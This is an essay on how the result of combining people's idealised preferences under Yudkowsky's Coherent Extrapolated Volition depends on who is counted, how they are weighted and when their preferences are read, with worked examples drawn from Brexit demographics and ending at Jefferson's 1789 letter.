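# Aggregating idealised collective preferences when population size and timing matter

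## Idealised collective preferences, and why numbers and dates can change them

An idealised preference is what a person would want under better conditions, such as fuller information and longer reflection. The idea predates the current debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the economists John Harsanyi and Yew-Kwang Ng both called for using idealised preferences in moral philosophy.

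Some proposals go further and would use idealised preferences to settle a question for a whole group, by working out what each member would want on reflection and combining the answers. In the best-known of these, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity's idealised preferences agree on. The worry behind it, which Muehlhauser and Helm describe as common among researchers, is that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for anyone to stop, so that a mismatch between its goals and human ones could end in disaster.

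The result of combining many people's idealised preferences can depend on how many people hold each view and, because people change, on when their preferences are assessed. A baby boom, a wave of migration or a ten-year delay could therefore change the result even if nobody's reasoning had become better or worse.

### Fred and the boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The person he asks knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request but not help him, and there are several ways to explain why. Fred would be happier on opening box B. If he took box A, he would predictably wish he had taken B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and chose A only because of a guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for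 B.

Fred's request for box A is his decision. His wish for box B is what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is an idealised preference as defined above. Extrapolation means working out the idealised preference from the person as he is. Here this step is so short that most people skip it and say that Fred wants box B.

Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for the gap between a person's present self and the idealised selves they might become. The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. Suppose someone asks Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, what he would want the code of a safe superintelligent machine to look like. To answer, he would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably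 design different machines, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of those later selves. Even so, some of Fred's present wishes already bear on the matter. Even if he does not know what a paperclip is, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system in them.

### What CEV asks

CEV applies extrapolation to humankind as a whole. It is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Each condition describes a change to a model of the people who actually exist.

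The diamond example illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. He extends "thinking faster" to include thinking better as well as thinking for longer.

Yudkowsky illustrates the condition about the people we wished we were with another example about Fred. Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve hurts others and has to be stopped, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded, the thought of the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The condition about growing up farther together means that the model should include people's influence on one another,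 rather than show what each would become "alone in a padded cell".

Under the rest of the definition, the AI should use these results to act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that strong agreement is not countered by strong disagreement, and leave options open elsewhere. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example. On reflection, nearly everyone might want no machine to turn them into paperclips, but they might still disagree about pizza toppings however much they reflected. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone.

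Yudkowsky preferred this indirect approach to programming in a list of good values partly because programmers, he wrote, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". They may also be wrong. The Arbital page gives the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and instructing it to bring about glorious deaths in battle, and a list written today might look no better to people in a few centuries. Yudkowsky also wanted to give his contemporaries as little reason as possible to fight over the machine, and a procedure that includes everybody gives them less reason than one that favours the builders.

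Researchers still discuss CEV more than twenty years later, often to explain how their own approaches differ from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) is more critical. It describes CEV as perhaps the most perfect expression of the belief that humanity has a hidden goal which an AI must help to discover, and considers this framing not very useful.

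### Preferences that nobody casts

An idealised preference differs from a vote in that nobody casts it. A voter acts at a known time, and an official records the vote, which can be recounted. Yudkowsky admits that there is no "little display built into the back of your neck" from which to read a volition. Someone has to define a method, supply it with facts about the person, and then decide whether to believe the result. A method does not extrapolate volition just because it is called volition-extrapolating. Yudkowsky points out that one could give the same name to a process that models a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves.

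Even the total would be an estimate. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition, and he thinks this might be good enough to act on.

According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), what people voluntarily do reveals only part of what humanity wants, and an observer may infer some of the rest, but the whole keeps changing. A modest inference is that someone who agrees that dogs are man's best friend, and that nobody should harm people's friends, very likely also thinks that nobody should harm dogs. CEV requires much larger inferences. *Position* (2026), which argues for holding AI to a fixed floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem", whereas people can already check a machine's accuracy against outside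 facts.

Because there are no ballots, people also don't have to take part to be counted. In an election, people who stay at home don't affect the tally. The Arbital version of CEV includes very young children and members of uncontacted tribes, who need not even know that the procedure exists. Adding a person can therefore change the result without that person doing anything. If that person later complains that the procedure has misread them, there is no ballot to check. Yudkowsky thinks that between human beings the complaint should win, so nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. He would give a sufficiently capable AI more latitude, which relies heavily on extrapolated preferences that nobody can inspect.

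### A first step that may replace itself

Yudkowsky intended CEV as an initial dynamic, a starting procedure whose purpose is "to ask what solution we want", and did not mean it to run the world for ever. Once the AI had a fair approximation of humanity's idealised preferences, it would use them to find out what humanity wanted in CEV's place. The answer might be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution, or an orderly shutdown. He left out a bill of rights for this reason. He guessed that the successor would contain one, but he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten himself. He also expected direct voting to take over gradually, as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

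The same thinking explains why he began with a collective procedure instead of having the AI grant each person their own extrapolated wish. Humanity could move from a collective start to an individual arrangement if it wanted to, but not the reverse, because separate individual wishes would give it no way to rewrite the rules that govern how people affect one another.

Baum argues that the starting choices matter even if the procedure can correct them later, so designers cannot just "let the AI figure it out". Any process that reconsiders who should count must already count some people, in some way. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky concedes much of this. Different starting definitions might settle into different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he was willing to accept any of them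 that made a nice place to live. Someone who would do well under one endpoint and badly under another has less reason to accept whichever one results.

### The four choices

Baum divides the designer's decisions into standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they value) and aggregation (how to combine the findings). It helps to treat the date as a fourth decision, because populations turn over and people change their minds.

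The designer must choose the base, the set of individuals whose preferences enter the procedure. Yudkowsky chose humanity "as they exist today", a choice others dispute. Every birth or death before the designer draws up the list changes how many people hold each view. The designer must also give each member a weight, which determines how much that member's preferences count in the combined result. Equal weights are the usual assumption.

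The reading date is when the designer fixes both who belongs to the base and what preferences they start with. A reading taken thirty years later would start with partly different people, and many of those included both times would have changed their opinions.

The method of extrapolation covers what information to supply, how long the imagined reflection should last, and whether people reflect alone or together. Dates matter because reflection starts from what a person believed when the reading took place. Numbers may matter too if people reflect together, since a more widely held view will have more people to argue for it. Baum doubts that reflecting together is always better, because groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and much of the best moral philosophy came from people who worked largely alone.

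The last step is the aggregation rule, which combines individual preferences into one collective result. Under simple majority rule, the result depends on the size of each group, while CEV also considers how strongly people feel. Weighing strength of feeling requires a common scale for different people, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies this as an assumption that arguments for adding up preferences typically depend on.

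These choices arise outside CEV too. Baum (2024) notes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that elections embody them by giving each person roughly one vote, and markets by giving the rich more influence. A designer can also make them unknowingly, so a system may have an aggregation rule that nobody wrote down. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on aligning AI with human values often combines different people's values implicitly or indirectly.

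### Three kinds of dependence

Suppose the base consists of 100 people and someone has worked out their idealised preferences. Sixty favour plan X and forty favour plan Y, so X wins by simple majority.

The result can depend on the total number of people under some rules, but not under majority rule. If every person in the example had nine like-minded companions, the split would be 600 to 400, and X would still win. Majority rule is replication invariant, meaning that multiplying every group by the same factor leaves the result unchanged. By contrast, a rule that adopts a plan only when at least 500 people support it would adopt no plan for the population of 100 but would adopt X for the population of 1,000, even though opinion divides in the same proportions in both.

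The outcome can also depend on the relative size of groups. If 30 supporters of Y are added to the original 100 people, Y wins by 70 to 60, although nobody has changed their mind. The new supporters could be added by birth, by migration or, if the base admits AI systems, by copying.

The result may also depend on timing. If the population stays the same 100 people but eleven switch from X to Y between spring and autumn, a spring reading favours X by 60 to 40 and an autumn reading favours Y by 51 to 49. When people formed their preferences can matter as much as when someone reads them. Baum mentions poor people who have adapted to poverty by wanting less. Such adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have, may persist long after those options improve.

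Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would remove much of this, because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning. If each person would reach the same conclusion starting from their opinions at any date, changing the date would not change what that person contributes. The eleven people in the example would reach the same conclusions whether the reading took place in spring or in autumn. The headcount could still matter, though. If sixty people reliably reached X and forty reliably reached Y, adding thirty more who reached Y would reverse the result. Numbers would stop mattering under majority rule only if different people agreed after reflection, which is much more to hope for.

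## Deciding whose preferences count

Adding members to the base can reverse the result, so the designer has to decide who belongs to it. Seth Baum argues that this question of standing arises even for designers who write the AI's ethics directly instead of combining people's views. They still have to decide whether future generations, or the AI itself, count.

Those outside the base can still benefit if its members care about them. A dog, for example, may do well because the people in the base are fond of dogs. But the dog's own preferences have no weight, and its protection lasts only as long as people's fondness does. Much of the disagreement about the base is over whether this indirect protection is enough.

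### Everyone now alive

Yudkowsky gives equal weight to each of the roughly eight billion people alive. The Arbital account of CEV includes people with no power to demand a place, even cryonics patients (people frozen at death in the hope of revival) if anyone could retrieve them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and that the powerless will live in the future the AI shapes. It adds that their relatives might take offence at their exclusion, and that every exception makes the boundary more complicated.

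Yudkowsky gives three arguments for including only living humans in the base, and mammals illustrate all three. First, a wider base could make an error permanent. The designer may be wrong to think that other mammals should help decide the future, and once included, they would have a say in every later decision. Second, nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want. Third, the animals might outvote humanity and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals.

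Yudkowsky also argues that living people can later widen the group whose preferences count. If people would, after thinking about it properly, want animals to have a say, that wish is already among their idealised preferences, and the AI will act on it. In his 2004 example, the programmers would start with humanity, and the majority could extend citizenship to chimpanzees when the procedure next rewrote itself.

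His remaining argument is that people can agree on "everyone alive" as the boundary without conflict. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point, one that people tend to settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Alice cannot easily persuade Carol and Dennis to support an AI that follows her idealised preferences and ignores Bob's. Bob has the same difficulty, so including everybody is the obvious compromise. Other mammals do not fund the project or threaten to obstruct it, so leaving them out provokes no conflict with them.

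Only this last argument, about being fair and avoiding a fight, explains why the base should include eight billion people rather than a few hundred. As the Arbital account acknowledges, the other two would equally support a base made up only of the project's contributors. The contributors could be wrong to include the rest of humanity, whose idealised preferences might contain "some spectacular horror", and they could always admit everyone else later if they came to favour it on reflection.

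### Wider bases

The dead have a good claim to be included. They were human, their idealised preferences are less likely to be alien than those of any other excluded group, and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Yudkowsky mentions, helped to make AI possible. Yudkowsky replies that the living can include the dead if they think it just, and that dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard cannot object if they don't. Including them would also be difficult in practice, because most of the dead left no record from which anyone could extrapolate their preferences.

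Counting the preferences of the dead could let them outvote everyone alive. By the usual estimates, well over 100 billion people have been born, so the dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one. Suppose a simple majority decides among 100 billion dead people and eight billion living ones. If 55% of the dead favoured plan Y, it would beat plan X by 55 billion to 53 billion, even if every living person and all the rest of the dead favoured X.

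Future people have a different claim to be counted, because they will have to live with the result. The Arbital account counts young children partly because they will be present in the future, but that reason applies equally to a child born a week after the list closes. Yudkowsky weighed "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" against the six billion people alive in 2004 and still counted only the living, because they "carry the seed complexity" from which later minds will grow. He thought at least some of the key decisions rightly belonged to them. If the base included even one trillion future people, the living would hold less than 1% of the weight, and the result would depend almost entirely on forecasts about people who do not yet exist.

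A base of all possible humans is the only one that births and deaths would not alter, because they don't change who could exist. But for almost any preference, there is some possible human who holds it, and a headcount over an unlimited set yields no percentages. The designer would therefore have to decide how much each possible person counts, and that decision would largely determine the result. The Arbital account considers an even wider base, all the sapient beings that an AI suspects exist anywhere, and objects that many of them might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's.

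Yudkowsky suggested that if the idealised preferences of the living turned out appalling, the programmers might instead extrapolate from an "idealized generic human" or an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people in the "99% niceness bracket". He would allow them about three tries. Choosing one option out of three gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-two logarithm of three), whereas searching through many starting points for one they liked would be gerrymandering.

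The case for including animals is that a very powerful AI would decide their fate as well as ours, and that many of them can suffer. But other mammals outnumber humans, and if fish and insects were also included, our share of the base would be close to zero. In the Arbital account, Yudkowsky prefers to protect animals through the people who care about them. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small minority who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. This works only if the aggregation rule accounts for how strongly people feel. People who care about animals would also have to use influence on them that they could have used for something else, which Yudkowsky thinks is fair to everyone who does not share their concern.

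### Narrower bases

The best argument for counting only the contributors' preferences starts from the possibility that most people are selfish. Yudkowsky imagines that 90% of humanity would, even after reflection, want a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. Fairness to the 90% would then conflict with fairness to their victims, and the contributors might regret having built the machine. He would let the contributors approve or reject the result, but would still count everyone's preferences in producing it.

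In a base of 1,000 contributors, each person would have eight million times as much weight as in a base of eight billion. The result would also be far more sensitive to changes in who is included. Hiring thirty people could reverse a close decision among 1,000, whereas thirty births would almost never change a decision among eight billion.

Yudkowsky tests narrow bases by asking what advice people would give to a builder whose values they detest. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and wonder what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building one. They can't expect him to include only Muslims. The most they can ask is that he include the whole world, so they should do the same. This test rules out any base that someone would recommend only because they or their friends are in it. It is less useful for choosing between "everyone alive" and "everyone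 who has ever lived", because either could be sincere advice to an opponent.

Another way to narrow the base is to give more weight to wise and kind people, or to stand-ins for them such as Nobel laureates. Yudkowsky dislikes the idea, which he says "smacks of disenfranchisement". Somebody has to define wisdom, and if the programmers do, they have taken over the world by proxy. The wisest people alive also may not be wise enough. He asks why the programmers wouldn't extrapolate everyone's preferences if they have to extrapolate those of the wise anyway.

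### Would the living let anyone else in?

Starting with the living is much harder to defend if they might refuse to admit others who deserve a place. In the earlier example of 100 people, sixty would favour plan X on reflection and forty would favour plan Y. Thirty outsiders also favour Y. If the 100 vote on whether to admit them, and each member cares mainly about which plan wins, the sixty supporters of X will refuse. If the designer had instead put all 130 in the base from the start, a proposal to expel the thirty would fail by 70 votes to 60, and Y would win. In both cases the members vote to keep the base as it is, so the designer's initial choice of members determines who counts and which plan wins.

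The example also weakens the argument that a wider base might lock in an error, because a narrow base can do so too. If leaving the thirty out was a mistake, the people who benefit from that mistake decide whether to correct it.

The British electoral reform of 1832 gives some support to this worry. The political theorist Robert Goodin discusses the reform in a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, a collection edited by Bowman (2022). The middle-class people who gained the vote became protective of institutions they had previously attacked, although a radical newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, had expected before the reform that new voters would help others to win the vote. Goodin finds their reversal unsurprising, because every new voter dilutes the power of the existing ones.

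Electorates do expand, as when men voted to enfranchise women, but women could organise and campaign for the vote. Animals, the dead and the unborn cannot, though they most need living people to be generous. Yudkowsky gives their inability to protest as one of the reasons for leaving them out.

Extrapolation might make people readier to share power, because they would know more about animal minds or have become more as they wished to be. But better information doesn't remove a real conflict of interest, and Yudkowsky does not claim that idealised people are always generous. He called it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity, if it formed one coherent bloc, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to prohibit this in advance because he feared that any such rule would add errors and give the programmers too much control. Outsiders have little assurance of being included if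 the base can expel its own members.

The Arbital account replies that if people would not choose to include animals even after full reflection, then including them "wasn't right" in the first place. This relies on the metaethical view behind CEV, that a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealised version of themselves would want. Someone who holds that view can accept the exclusion of animals, but the reply gives no reason to accept it to someone who thinks animals have a claim whether or not humans would recognise it, because the procedure consults only humans about whether animals count.

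### Rival weightings

A reply posted under the Arbital account disputes that giving every living person equal weight is the obvious point of agreement. The commenter imagines five people with different proposals. Alice wants equal weights for everyone alive. Bob wants equal weights for every creature whose preferences anyone could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their current influence. Dennis would count everybody who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to future generations. The commenter considers these a tiny fraction of the plausible options and denies that any of them is a strong Schelling point.

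These differences can decide the result. Suppose again that sixty of the 100 living people favour X and forty favour Y. Twenty of the 100 are rich and split 80% of all influence equally, and fifteen of those twenty favour Y. The other eighty split the remaining 20% equally. There are also 1,000 dead people, of whom 700 would have favoured X, and 5,000 future people, of whom 4,000 will favour Y.

| Weighting | Support for X | Support for Y | Winner |
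|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each living person | 60% | 40% | X |
| By present influence | 34% | 66% | Y |
| Equal for everyone who has ever lived | 69% | 31% | X |
| Equal for living and future people | 21% | 79% | Y |

Nobody's preferences differ from one row to the next.

The commenter then argues that equal weights undermine Yudkowsky's own aim of stopping people from fighting over the AI. The natural way to achieve that aim is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to cause trouble. The commenter adds that fairness doesn't settle the matter either. A person who became dictator of the world tomorrow and wanted to behave decently could redistribute all resources equally or leave them where they were, and people would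 have reasonable objections to both.

One possible answer is that a superintelligence would create so much wealth that shares would hardly matter. The commenter accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care how the rest of the world goes, and acting on those wishes takes resources that someone else would use differently. Someone replying to the comment points to sections since added to the account, on selfish majorities and on why everyone should be included, but doubts that they will satisfy the commenter.

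The commenter is right that a bargain among powerful people would be unlikely to produce equal weights. But weighting by influence has serious faults. It gives an uncontacted tribe almost no weight, and it rewards anyone who seizes influence before the designer measures it. Equal weights for the living are easier to state and check, which helps when people distrust one another. They are therefore a good candidate for agreement, but this does not show that people would converge on them without an argument.

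Equal weights are open to challenge even among the living. In his chapter of Bowman's collection, Axel Gosseries examines proposals to give the votes of elderly citizens less weight than those of the young. He finds the main arguments initially plausible but thinks they face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. The proposals matter more for a procedure like CEV than for an ordinary election, because CEV's result could last for centuries and every living person, old or young, would see only a small part of it.

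### The boundary problem

Political theorists face the same difficulty with ordinary electorates. They call the question of who should be entitled to take part in which democratic decision the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle it, because someone must first decide who may vote. Frederick Whelan, whom Goodin quotes, concluded in 1983 that democratic results therefore depend on earlier, "inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs to the community.

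Letting the base revise itself does not free CEV from this problem. David Miller, another contributor to the collection, divides the boundary problem into the constituency (who decides), the domain (where and to whom the decisions apply) and the scope (what the body may decide). In CEV, the constituency is people alive at one time, the domain is potentially everyone who will ever live, and the scope has no fixed limit. An ordinary electorate's decisions also affect outsiders and later generations, but those people can reverse many of the decisions or negotiate over them. A superintelligence's actions may be much harder to reverse.

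Theorists have proposed two main principles for deciding whose preferences count. Under the all-affected principle, all and only the people whom a decision relevantly affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, all and only the people relevantly subject to the decision should have a say, for example because a law binds them. A new tariff affects farmers abroad, so they have a claim to take part under the all-affected principle, but under the all-subjected principle they have one only if the law also binds them.

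The all-affected principle is attractive but soon includes a great many people. Goodin, who discussed it at length in 2007, recounts that the political scientist Robert Dahl called it "very likely the best general principle of inclusion" available. Dahl then recalled a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that his people should vote in United States elections because American politics affected them so much. Dahl found the thought troubling but told readers not to dismiss it. For a machine that could reshape the whole planet, the principle would include every living person and, unless "affected" is specially limited, animals and future people too.

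Whether the all-subjected principle would keep the base smaller depends largely on what it means to be subject to a decision. Ludvig Beckman, who defends the principle, understands law as an institutionalised system of norms. Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius reject several interpretations of "subject". Goodin also argues that the principle, properly applied, would extend the vote far beyond present electorates. CEV makes the question harder, because Yudkowsky suggests that its successor might set a few background rules for the world that work like laws of nature rather than legislation. His example of such a rule today is that people age and die. A horse would live under a rule of that kind, even though it can't obey or break a statute.

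Goodin's account of geography suggests another reason to doubt that only living people's preferences should count. He argues that states once had good reason to limit elections to people who lived near one another, because neighbours interacted most often and most deeply, so living nearby was a rough proxy for being affected. Now that people regularly affect others far away, he thinks the same reasoning supports giving some of those distant people votes. Being alive at the same time is a similar proxy. It may work well enough for decisions that a later parliament can undo, but it is a poor guide to who is affected by a decision that shapes every later century.

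Neither principle restricts the base to humans. Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg conclude that neither excludes AI systems as such, but that an AI would have to meet certain standards of agency and patiency, roughly the capacities to act and to be wronged. They are unsure whether any AI ever will. If one did, its copies might also have a claim.

### People whose existence depends on the decision

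Future people pose a difficulty that the dead and animals alive today do not, because the decision the base is supposed to make will help determine who they are and how many of them there will be. A major change in how people live alters who meets whom and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Over a few generations, two different plans would lead to almost entirely different populations. Derek Parfit called the moral puzzle that arises from this the non-identity problem. A designer therefore has no single list of future people to add to the base.

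One option is to count the people who will actually exist. Suppose 60 living people favour plan X and 40 favour plan Y. If the AI adopts X, 200 people will be born who favour X on reflection, making the total 260 to 40 for X. If it adopts Y, 200 different people will be born who favour Y on reflection, making the total 240 to 60 for Y. Most of the people who exist will favour whichever plan the AI adopts, so the rule doesn't determine which one it should adopt.

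The designer could count everyone who would exist under either plan. X then wins by 260 to 240. But if Y led to the birth of 1,000 people who favoured it, Y would win by 1,040 to 260. A plan can gain support by creating more supporters, and many of the people whose preferences count will never be born. Counting only people who will exist whatever the AI does avoids both problems. But when a decision has very wide effects, almost all of those people have already been conceived, so the base is again roughly the living.

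The all-affected principle is circular in the same way, because who is affected depends on what the AI decides, which depends on who belongs to the base. Arrhenius suggests in Bowman's collection that future people are entitled to representation by "guardian angels", who would vote in their interests. His main finding is that, with such representation, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, even if it contains more people who are each less well off.

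This can happen if votes are weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose. For example, under plan Y, 100 people each have a wellbeing of 40, and nobody else is born. Under plan X, the same 100 people each have 30, and another 1,000 people exist with a wellbeing of 2 each. Each of the 100 living people stands to lose 10 from X, which gives Y a weight of 1,000. If never existing counts as zero, each additional person stands to gain 2, so their guardian angels give X a weight of 2,000. X wins by 1,000, although every living person opposes it. This margin equals the difference in total wellbeing, which is 5,000 under X and 4,000 under Y.

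The result depends on treating existence as a benefit to the people who come to exist. Many philosophers deny that someone can be better off for existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. If these philosophers are right, the 1,000 additional people have no stake in whether they are born, and Y wins by 1,000 to zero. The designer would have to take a side in this dispute before counting any future people. Counting only living people avoids this problem, because no decision can change who is already alive, but future people would then depend on how much the living would care about them after reflection.

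## Choosing the date on which preferences are read

A base made up of everyone alive still needs a date. Roughly 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, so a list made in January differs from one made in December. Whoever chooses the date may therefore determine the result.

### Three ways to set the date

The simplest design is to read preferences once and act on the result from then on. This fixes whose preferences count and where the extrapolation starts, and nobody can change the result afterwards by having more children. The risk is that one generation's views become permanent. If its members share an error that reflection does not correct, later people will have to live with it even if they all recognise it.

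Alternatively, the designer could take a new reading every twenty years, with a new list of people each time. Each reading would be a chance to correct earlier errors and would include people born since the previous one. But some errors would be permanent. If the AI flooded a valley because of one reading, it could drain the valley after the next but could not restore the villages. A forty-year plan would also have to survive at least one more reading before it was finished.

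A continuously updated base adds people at birth, removes them at death, and follows whatever the current members want on reflection, so nobody has to wait for a say. However, the result may never settle, because people keep being born and dying. When opinion is almost evenly divided, small changes in the population could reverse the result repeatedly. The calculation might not finish either. If the AI needed a year to extrapolate everyone's preferences, the population would have changed before it had an answer. A designer could steady the process by requiring a rival plan to lead by five points before it replaced the current one, but the plan that came first could then stay in force with minority support.

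CEV doesn't exactly match any of these designs. It first reads the preferences of the people alive at the start, and the result determines whether preferences are read again. Yudkowsky wrote that initial dynamics "should not start out having already taken one-way steps". He expected humanity's extrapolated volition to change as people made new decisions, and wanted the AI to leave options open where it could not predict those decisions. But the people alive at the first reading decide how many of those options stay open.

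### A majority that dies out

Suppose an electorate of 100 people favours option X over option Y by 52 to 48. Each year two voters die, and 65% of those who die favour X. Two new voters replace them, and 30% of the newcomers favour X. On average X loses 1.3 supporters a year and gains 0.6, so its total falls by 0.7.

| Years from the start | Support for X | Support for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
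| 1 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 45.0 | 55.0 |

X loses its majority after about two years and ten months, although nobody has changed their mind. If preferences are read only once, X becomes permanent if the reading is at the start, and Y if it is three years later. With a reading every ten years, X stays in force for the first ten, even though the current majority opposes it for more than seven of those years. A continuously updated base switches to Y during the third year.

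The time until the result changes is the amount by which X's share exceeds one half, divided by the yearly loss in its share. The yearly loss is the proportion of voters replaced each year multiplied by the gap in support between those who leave and those who enter. Here that gives 0.02 ÷ (0.02 × 0.35), or about 2.9 years. A lead of 60 to 40 would last about 14 years at the same rates. Over several decades the rates would change, because the newcomers would also grow old and die. If 30% of every new group favoured X, support for X would fall to 30% and stay there.

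### The United Kingdom after 2016

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union (EU) by a majority of 1,269,501. Older voters tended to choose Leave and younger ones Remain. In 2018 Peter Kellner, a former president of the polling company YouGov, estimated in an article for *The Independent* how quickly deaths and new voters were reducing the majority.

He started from about 600,000 deaths a year. He assumed that 80% of those people had voted and that they had favoured Leave by two to one, and used this to estimate how many voters each side was losing. About 700,000 people reached voting age each year. In a YouGov survey, 65% of new voters were certain to vote in another referendum, and 87% of these would choose Remain.

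| Change per year | Remain | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who die | −160,000 | −320,000 |
| New voters | +395,000 | +60,000 |
| Net change | +235,000 | −260,000 |

The Leave majority was therefore shrinking by 495,000 a year, or about 1,350 a day, and would disappear on 19 January 2019 even if nobody changed their mind. YouGov ran the survey for the People's Vote campaign, which wanted another referendum, and the 87% figure came from only about 290 young people. But the result isn't very sensitive to that figure. If 80% of new voters had favoured Remain, the date would have been about four months later.

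Kellner used the calculation to question what it means to respect the verdict of the people. He argued that keeping to the 2016 result meant counting voters who had since died and leaving out almost two million people who had been too young to vote in 2016 but would be old enough by March 2019. A defender of the result could answer that every vote takes place on some date, and that a close vote could never settle anything for long if it lapsed as soon as enough voters on the winning side had died.

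The date of the change also depends on whether newcomers join the base. At Kellner's rates, deaths alone reduced the Leave majority by 160,000 a year and would have taken almost eight years to remove it. Kellner (2026) gives similar estimates in *Britain's pro-Brexit majority has literally died out*. He estimates that 3.8 million Leave voters and 2.1 million Remain voters have died since the referendum, leaving 14 million Remain voters and 13.6 million Leave voters. He thinks Remain may have taken the lead in 2025, about six years later than in the calculation that included new voters.

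These calculations leave out changes of mind, which may depend on age. Eichengreen, Mari and Thwaites (2018), in *Will Brexit Age Well?*, used more than 115,000 survey responses from over fifty years to separate the effects of age, birth year and nationwide swings in opinion. A single survey cannot separate age from birth year, because everyone who was 70 in 2016 was also born around 1946. They assumed that the effects of age and birth year change smoothly, while national opinion can shift suddenly. They found that people become more sceptical of the EU as they age, by about 30 percentage points over adult life, or roughly half a point a year.

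In the example of 100 voters, an ageing effect of that size would make X's majority last about nine years instead of three. Each year, the 98 surviving voters would become half a percentage point more likely to favour X, which would win back about 0.5 of the 0.7 votes X loses. Eichengreen and colleagues expected ageing to cancel only part of the effect of replacement in Britain, and thought that nationwide swings and turnout would matter more than either.

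Later figures support them on the swings. *2016 Leave majority 'has literally died out', polling expert reveals* (Herbert, 2025) reports Kellner's estimates from December 2025. Deaths had turned the Leave lead of 1.3 million into a Remain lead of 0.1 million, and new voters had added 2 million to that. After changes of mind, the majority for rejoining was 8.1 million. Deaths and new voters therefore accounted for about 3.4 million of the 9.4 million shift, and changes of mind for the other 6 million. By October 2026, Kellner put the majority at 9 million in *The Brexit majority has gone for ever*.

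Polls differ on how many Leave voters have changed sides. More in Common's *10 years on* (2026) found that 48% of Britons would vote to rejoin and 28% to stay out, and that 18% of those who had voted Leave would now rejoin. A YouGov poll in April 2026, which Kellner (2026) cites in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, put that last figure at 22%. The wording of the question matters even more. In July 2025, 54% of voters supported rejoining and 32% opposed it. When YouGov told them that Britain might have to join major policy areas it had previously stayed out of, support fell to 36% and opposition rose to 45%. The old terms may no longer be on offer, so a later vote may be unable to restore what an earlier one gave up.

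The difference between replacement and changes of mind matters for idealised preferences, because extrapolation from a fixed date could anticipate only the changes of mind. According to Kellner, 57% of Leave voters in 2017 expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall, and by 2024 most felt those hopes had been dashed. In 2016, an accurate model of what they would want if they knew more might have predicted their disappointment. But a reading in 2016 would still leave out everyone born later, though this matters less if reflection would lead them to the same answer as the people already in the base.

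### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter written in September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it yields without owning it.

Jefferson's argument begins with a single landowner, whose claim to his land ends when he dies. The landowner has no natural right to make the next occupant pay his debts. If he had, he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. Heirs often take on debts along with an estate, but only because the law of their society requires it. No higher society exists to impose such a law on whole generations, so Jefferson thought that generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

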